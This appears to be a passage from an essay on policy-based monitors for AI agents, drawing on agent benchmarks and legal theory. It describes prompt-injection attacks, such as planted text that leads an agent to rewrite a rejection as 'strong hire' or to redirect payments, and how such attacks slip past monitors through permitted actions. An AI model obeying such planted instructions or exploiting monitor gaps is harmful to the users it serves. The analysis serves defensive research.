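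The design of the attacks, along with the longer tasks, may also have contributed to the lower figures on Toolathlon. The benchmark had no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote some and deliberately aimed them at the tools and data each task needed. In one task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants it to change a rejection to a "strong hire". The agent has to be able to write that file, so no rule about tools or file names can stop the attack.

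AgentDojo's attacks are easier to exclude because many depend on the same fact. Yu and colleagues found that seven of the nine attack goals in its simulated bank depended on who would receive the money. A single good condition on recipients can therefore block a large share of the listed attacks. The percentage blocked partly reflects the choice of attacks, and it would fall if the benchmark's designers added more that worked through the wording of a message.

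Real agents rarely behave as badly as Tiffany and colleagues assumed. Palumbo and colleagues ran ordinary agents on AgentDojo under FORGE's rules and repeated the user's request in the prompt as a further defence. Counting only attacks that had an actual effect, 12 of 4,745 succeeded under one policy and 10 under another. These figures are much lower than Sapien's, but they also reflect the models' own resistance to planted instructions. All the successful attacks changed only the agent's final answer, which FORGE does not check. Sapien has the same limitation, and one goal, which was just to make the agent output a sentence, accounted for 36% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo.

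### Errors in the policies

The test of a hijacked agent also exposed policies that were looser than necessary. Some policies for Toolathlon restricted the agent to a folder when they could have named the exact file. In AgentDojo, one policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change but not who could receive the money. Another used the wrong name for a parameter, which left the real parameter unrestricted. Such mistakes accounted for 1.8% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 16% of those on Toolathlon. Anyone who compared the policy with the request and the tool's documentation could have corrected them, so they have little to do with open texture.

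Other policies were too strict. One checked for "London Luxury Hotel", as the user had written it, but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another task, the user asked the agent to change a "standing order" for rent, and the model check refused because the bank had recorded the rent as a one-time payment. The first failure was a simple mismatch of names, while the second was closer to a question of interpretation, namely whether the rent payment counts as a standing order. Even so, almost any person would have known which payment the user meant.

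These mistakes reduced task completion only slightly overall. Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. Agents resolved 84% of blocked actions on Toolathlon within one retry. On AgentDojo, only 31% of blocked calls were followed by an allowed call, because the monitor usually blocked a step the task depended on and the agent had no other way to do it.

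A precise restriction can even let an agent use a tool that a cruder policy would block. In one case, a language model wrote an allowlist that prohibited all email because the user had not asked for any. The agent's task list included a reply to someone, so the task failed. Sapien set its email rule after the agent had read the list, and allowed an email only to the person who had sent the list.

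### Choices among permitted actions

Enforced limits can greatly reduce the actions an agent can take. An agent with hundreds of tools may be allowed only to read some feedback and write one file, and these limits hold however badly the model behaves. This is valuable, especially if the agent could otherwise delete a database or empty a bank account. But the agent still has to choose among the remaining actions, and those choices may be the ones that most need judgment.

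Most attacks that got past Sapien used only permitted actions. In 82.1% of the successful attacks on AgentDojo and 84% of those on Toolathlon, separating good behaviour from bad required a semantic judgment that fixed code could not make. Usually the harm was in the content of a file, a message or an answer. An honest agent has to make the same kind of judgment. If an interviewer writes "very impressive, though I'd worry about putting her in charge of a team", the agent compiling the feedback has to decide how to describe that opinion, and the rule that restricts it to one file doesn't help it decide.

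Sapien's rules are loosest when the user's request leaves the most to interpret. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request leads Sapien to write a wide policy that may permit harmful calls. If a user says "handle my inbox", the policy can't be much more specific than the request. If the user says "reply to Bob" and two Bobs have written, the policy permits a reply to either, and one of them may be an attacker.

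A limit can remove a choice if it leaves only one suitable action. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the only invoice from a supplier called Acme. A policy that fixes the supplier and takes the amount from the invoice leaves the agent nothing to interpret, which is further evidence against the conservation claim. The refund policy leaves the agent some choice. If Ben sent the user $20 last week and Chloe sent $300, the policy permits a payment to either of them. Because it checks the recipient and the amount separately, it would also let the agent send Ben $300.

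The agent can also choose to do nothing. Sapien prevents unauthorized calls, but Tiffany and colleagues note that it can't make an agent finish its task. Someone who persuades the agent that the Acme invoice is fake can stop the payment without breaking any rule. The airline's compensation rule can prevent the agent from paying a passenger who hasn't asked, but it doesn't make the agent recognize when a passenger has asked.

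None of this shows what share of an agent's choices still needs interpretation. Sapien's policies used an average of 0.6 scoped model checks per task on AgentDojo and 1.03 on Toolathlon, but these averages cover only the choices that a policy required a model to check. Many policies left message content unrestricted, so the agent decided what to write without any check.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues helps show what the remaining choices depend on. They gave their checking model the airline's full policy and the proposed tool call, but withheld the conversation between the customer and the airline's agent. The agent then failed in all 104 runs of tasks that required a change to a booking. When the checking model could also read the conversation, the agent succeeded in 26% of them. The policy and the call were the same in both conditions, so whether a change was legitimate must often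 have depended on what the customer had said.

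## Is it better for designers and labelers to judge than for the agent?

Whether a booking change is legitimate can depend on what the customer has just said. This makes it hard to settle scope terms in advance, because an engineer labeling a file can't read a conversation that hasn't happened yet. But an agent that reads the conversation also reads any instructions an attacker has planted there, so having more information doesn't necessarily make it the better judge.

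### When it pays to decide in advance

Lawyers call this a choice between rules and standards. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because the legislature decides what is too fast before anyone drives. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. Kaplow (1992) compared their costs in *Rules Versus Standards*. Rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges their conduct later. A legislature writes a rule once, but people have to interpret a standard in every case, so rules become more attractive as similar cases become more common.

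The same comparison works for an agent. Let F be the cost of writing a rule and labeling the data, and n the number of requests. Let r be the average cost of a request under the rule, including the harm from wrong decisions, and s the average cost if the agent judges each request itself. The rule is cheaper when

F + rn < sn, which means n > F / (s − r) if s is greater than r.

In an invented example, Norwood would spend $9,000 to define "confidential" and label its files. A wrong decision costs the company $40 on average. The rule gets 3% of requests wrong, so r is $1.20. The agent gets 5% wrong and needs an extra model call costing 10 cents, so s is $2.10. The rule becomes cheaper after 10,000 requests. Norwood would reach that point in 20 days at 500 requests a day, but in 20 years at 500 a year.

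The result depends heavily on the error rates. If the rule got more than 5.25% of requests wrong, it would cost more per request than the agent, and no number of requests would make it worthwhile. The cost of individual mistakes also varies widely around the $40 average. Norwood might prefer a rule that makes more mistakes overall if nearly all of them are harmless refusals and the agent occasionally leaks the whole customer database.

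Kaplow separates when to decide from how much detail to include. A rule may be over-inclusive because it draws too few distinctions, though people often blame deciding early. Norwood's ontology blocked a testimonial that was already on the company's website. If an exception for published records costs $400 to write and test, and each wrongful refusal costs $40, the exception pays for itself at the tenth testimonial. An exception isn't worth writing for a request that will probably arise only once. Norwood then has to rely on whoever handles the request to get it right, or accept the mistake.

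### Early decisions are harder to sway

Dutch student grants show what can go wrong when officials judge each case as it arrives. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how officials once decided who was poor enough for a grant and how much each student got. The officials gave women less than men because, they reasoned, women could sew their own clothes. The head of the department sometimes saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone who could afford a car could afford an education.

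A program that calculates grants from recorded income has no information about the car. Its designers could still have written a lower grant for women into the rules, and the program would have applied it to every woman in the country. But anyone who read the rules could have found that provision and objected, which is much harder when the prejudice is in the minds of many officials. Bovens and Zouridis also cite a study by Groothuis and Svensson, which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them.

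Like the old grants official, a language model may be influenced by anything in its context, whether or not it should be. A label that somebody attached last month does not change even if the user writes "urgent" or claims to be the chief executive. This is why the monitor in Palumbo and colleagues' test could prevent leaks that a warning in the agent's prompt failed to prevent.

Written rules are also easier to test. Yu and colleagues replayed old conversations through a compiled rule and discovered that it had reversed a telephone company's policy. They could trust the result because the rule would make the same decisions once deployed. An operator can also replay conversations through a model, but may have to do so many times to learn how often its answer changes.

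Early judgment protects against hostile text only when an attacker can't influence the labels. If a classifier labels emails as they arrive, a sender can write one that misleads the classifier, and the monitor will then enforce the wrong label. Early judgment is therefore safest when the labeler relies on something the attacker doesn't control, such as the company's list of employees.

### What the labeler could not know

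Hart thought that people who write rules have two handicaps: they are relatively ignorant of the facts of future cases, and their aims are relatively indeterminate. The second is less obvious but may be harder to remedy. Imagine that Norwood has sold a heater that turns out to catch fire, and late one evening someone from the manufacturer asks the agent for the phone numbers of everyone who bought one. When Norwood labeled its customer list "confidential", nobody had decided how much privacy to give up to prevent a fire, so the labeler would not have known what to do even if they had known about the heater.

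Bix (1991), in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, reports that Hart considered the open texture of legal rules an advantage because it lets people interpret a rule reasonably in situations its writers did not or could not foresee. An agent told "do not share confidential data" could decide that the risk of fire justifies releasing the numbers, whereas a monitor that reads only the label has to refuse.

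But a thief who wanted the phone numbers might tell the same story. Hart had courts in mind, where a judge hears both sides and a higher court can reverse the decision. An agent that answers late in the evening may have heard only from the thief. The advantage of leaving a term open therefore depends on who interprets it and whether they can check what they are told. In the heater case, it would be better for the agent to wake a manager than to decide alone or refuse outright.

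A fixed rule may leave no way to use good evidence of unusual circumstances. Dutch drivers could once ask a public prosecutor to reduce a speeding fine if they could convincingly show that a traffic sign had been missing. In 1990 the Netherlands moved these offences to a largely automated system with fixed penalties. According to Bovens and Zouridis, such reductions then became impossible, because the law did not allow them and the new organization was not equipped to make them. They call this digital rigidity, and argue that treating people alike can be arbitrary when it ignores relevant differences.

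The missing sign has the same structure as Fuller's army truck. Schauer describes the truck as an example of the familiar conflict between a rule's text and its purpose. A rule that excludes the truck is over-inclusive if its purpose was to keep the park quiet and safe, because a truck on a pedestal threatens neither. The same rule is under-inclusive if it admits a noisy generator that nobody would call a vehicle.

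Telling the agent to follow a rule's purpose whenever the two conflict would replace an over-inclusive rule with another question of interpretation. Schauer distinguishes the purpose that a reasonable person might see in a law from what its drafters actually had in mind. Norwood's drafters may have been thinking only of a fine from a regulator, while a reasonable reader would suppose that they wanted to protect customers. An agent could reach different decisions depending on which of these it took to be the purpose.

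A label that was right when someone assigned it can also become wrong later. In *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, Sileno (2024) writes that people should ask of any system trained on labeled data whether the rationale behind the labels is still the same when the system runs. Norwood's price list may be confidential until the day of a product launch and serve as an advertisement afterwards. An agent that knows the date could work this out, but a label stays "confidential" until someone changes it or it expires.

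Old judgments can remain in effect after people no longer know about them. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) examines the software that the Netherlands used for child benefits and income tax. The computer decided 77% of child benefit applications by itself in 2014, and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns submitted each year. Both systems had been added to over many years, and even IT experts could not separate the decision rules from the rest of the process. Agencies also reused one another's data, sometimes without a shared definition, if it meant "approximately the same thing". Judging in advance saves effort because the judgments can be reused, but they may then be applied to questions that the people who made them never considered.

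### Who authorized the engineer?

The people who write the definitions may have no authority to make policy. Bovens and Zouridis argue that when software replaced the officials who dealt with the public, discretion passed to system designers, legal staff and IT experts, who decided how to define vague terms. For example, the designers of the student grant software adopted an interpretation of the rules on travel expenses that an administrative court later rejected.

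Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) makes a stronger version of this objection about American government agencies, arguing that programmers routinely change the substance of rules when they translate them into code. The programmers don't intend to make policy, but their changes can affect large numbers of people and are hard for the public and the courts to see. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), which covers the same problem, attributes wrong rules in benefits systems more often to mistakes and inattention than to deliberate choice.

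Citron also describes how automation can affect policy before anyone writes code. She cites a legal services worker who said that IT specialists in Massachusetts dissuaded officials from adopting benefits policies that would be difficult and expensive to automate. The same could happen when a company writes policy for its agent. If Norwood drops an exception for emergencies because no engineer can write a predicate for "emergency", the choice of notation has changed the policy, and comparing the final policy with the encoded rule would not reveal the change.

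The legal part of Citron's argument doesn't apply directly to a private company, which may let an engineer define "confidential." The objection also doesn't favor the agent, which has no more authority to set policy than the engineer does. It is mainly a reason to have somebody with authority approve the definitions. Approving a page of written rules is easier than approving thousands of separate decisions by a model.

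Zouridis and colleagues point out that ministers and senior managers must still formally approve each new application or link between systems, but in practice this may not be much of a check. They describe a small group of software developers at the Dutch agency that collects traffic fines, who worked in a separate building and periodically proposed changes. The developers steered much of the software's development without any formal power to decide. A manager who approves such a change may not realize that it also settles what a word means.

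Some later research challenges the idea that formalization moves discretion at all. Zouridis and colleagues cite a study by Jorna and Wagenaar (2007), which found that officials in automated agencies kept room for interpretation, but that the technology concealed it. An official who can no longer override a decision may still be able to choose how to enter the facts. The hospital agent had the same freedom when it filled in the `purpose` field, because it could write "patient care" and the monitor would apply the policy to that entry. Some of the judgment may therefore stay where it was and become harder to notice, because the record contains only a completed field.

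### Refusing by default and asking a person

Operators can reduce these problems without giving every decision to either the labeler or the agent. The simplest precaution is to deny by default, which handles missing labels and items nobody anticipated. Norwood could permit the agent to send only files labeled "public", instead of forbidding it to send files labeled "confidential". A file without a label would then stay inside the company. Denying by default doesn't help when a file has the wrong label, and it would not help the people with dangerous heaters.

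It can also cause a great many unnecessary interruptions. Yao and colleagues estimated that even a milder precaution, asking for approval unless a tool's author has marked the tool as safe, would do this. But their estimates are based on existing code, so they do not show how users would respond to so many requests.

Another option is to leave the term open and specify who will decide it. Crafa (2022), in *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi*, accepts that putting promises into code "does not solve the problem but moves it into another dimension". Crafa describes Stipula, a programming language for contracts, which lets the parties name an authority to settle questions that software can't. In one example, a customer tries out some software under a license. The customer must not publish the results during the trial, and the seller must answer questions within ten hours. If the seller breaks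 the agreement, the authority can run this part of the program, shown here with simplified symbols:

```
@Trial Authority : compensateLicensee {
    wallet -> Licensee
    token  -> Licensor
} => @End
```

The first line allows only the authority to take this step, and only during the trial. The customer then gets back the money held in the contract's wallet, the seller gets back the token that gives access to the software, and the contract ends. The program doesn't define a breach, so the authority has to judge whether one occurred, but the code fixes who has that power and what happens next. Norwood could similarly write a rule that sends every request involving a contractor to its privacy officer.

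Such a rule works only if the program can recognize which cases to pass on. The Dutch child benefit system sent applications to an official if they had been flagged for possible fraud, or if they had an international element and the database lacked information. A program can easily detect a birth abroad, but nothing in Norwood's anonymized sales table, which identified the only hospital in a small town, would have prompted a program to escalate the case. Escalation therefore suits doubts that somebody has anticipated and helps least with the unforeseen cases that interested Waismann.

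The person who receives the case may also defer to the machine. Groothuis and Svensson found that most errors occurred where the expert system gave officials incomplete support, because they relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that a mixture of human and automated judgment may therefore be worse than either alone. The evidence from agents is more encouraging, though limited. In Yu and colleagues' airline test, agents completed at least as many tasks under rules that required confirmation. But the customers were simulated, so they didn't get the confirmation fatigue that Costa and colleagues describe.

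### Reasons, appeals and reviews

A person can review a decision properly only if there is a record of how it was reached. Citron found that automated benefits systems in Colorado and Texas did not record the facts and rules behind each small decision. Hearing officers also tended to presume that the computer was right, so applicants had to show it was wrong without being able to see what it had done.

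Some agent systems already keep part of the necessary record. Yu and colleagues' compiler stores the policy sentence it derived each rule from, and Microsoft's Purview distinguishes labels that people chose from labels applied by default. When a label is disputed, it would also help to know what question the labeler was answering. If the record for Norwood's contractor read "issued an email address because he needed one for work", a reviewer would see that nobody had decided whether he could receive customers' data.

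People also need a practical way to object. When the Dutch traffic agency began sending automated fines, the notices did not include its telephone number. Bovens and Zouridis recommend hardship clauses, which allow exceptions when a rule produces a plainly unjust result, and a guarantee that staff will review a person's situation on request. Sileno goes further and argues that designers should build appeals and overruling into automated systems from the start. On this view, software can offer complete legal certainty only by preventing people from contesting its decisions.

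A successful appeal may not correct the data. In the systems that Zouridis and colleagues studied, staff could not delete a code they had recorded by mistake and later withdrawn. They could only add a note saying it was wrong. Norwood would have a similar problem if its agent had written ten summaries from a wrongly labeled file. The monitor would keep blocking the summaries until somebody also corrected the labels they had inherited.

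Appeals will probably reveal over-inclusive rules more often than under-inclusive ones. An employee who can't send a harmless file knows about it and has a reason to complain, but a customer whose account history went to the wrong contractor may never find out. If Norwood changed its rules only in response to complaints, it would tend to loosen them, even if the more serious mistakes were leaks.

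Cost can also discourage appeals. Citron points out that working out the logic of a computer system for a single hearing is very expensive, although the same error may have affected many other people. The sensible response is to treat a successful objection as evidence about the rule and check every similar decision. Spreading the cost over many cases then makes the investigation worthwhile, as it does for Kaplow's rules.

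Scheduled reviews can find mistakes that nobody has reported. Schauer notes that disputes that reach court are an unrepresentative sample of the situations a law covers, and that Hart thought some legal theorists had exaggerated the law's uncertainty by concentrating on them. Norwood could avoid this error by reviewing a random sample of its agent's decisions, including those the monitor allowed. Reviewers would need to read the files themselves, because checking the labels alone would show only that the monitor had followed them.

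How often to do this depends on how quickly the categories go out of date. In the invented example, the rule began with an error rate of 3% and would be worse than the agent above 5.25%. If the error rate rose by one percentage point a year, it would reach that threshold after two years and three months. When Norwood wrote the rule, it could not know how fast the error rate would rise, but it could estimate this from a random sample after the first year.
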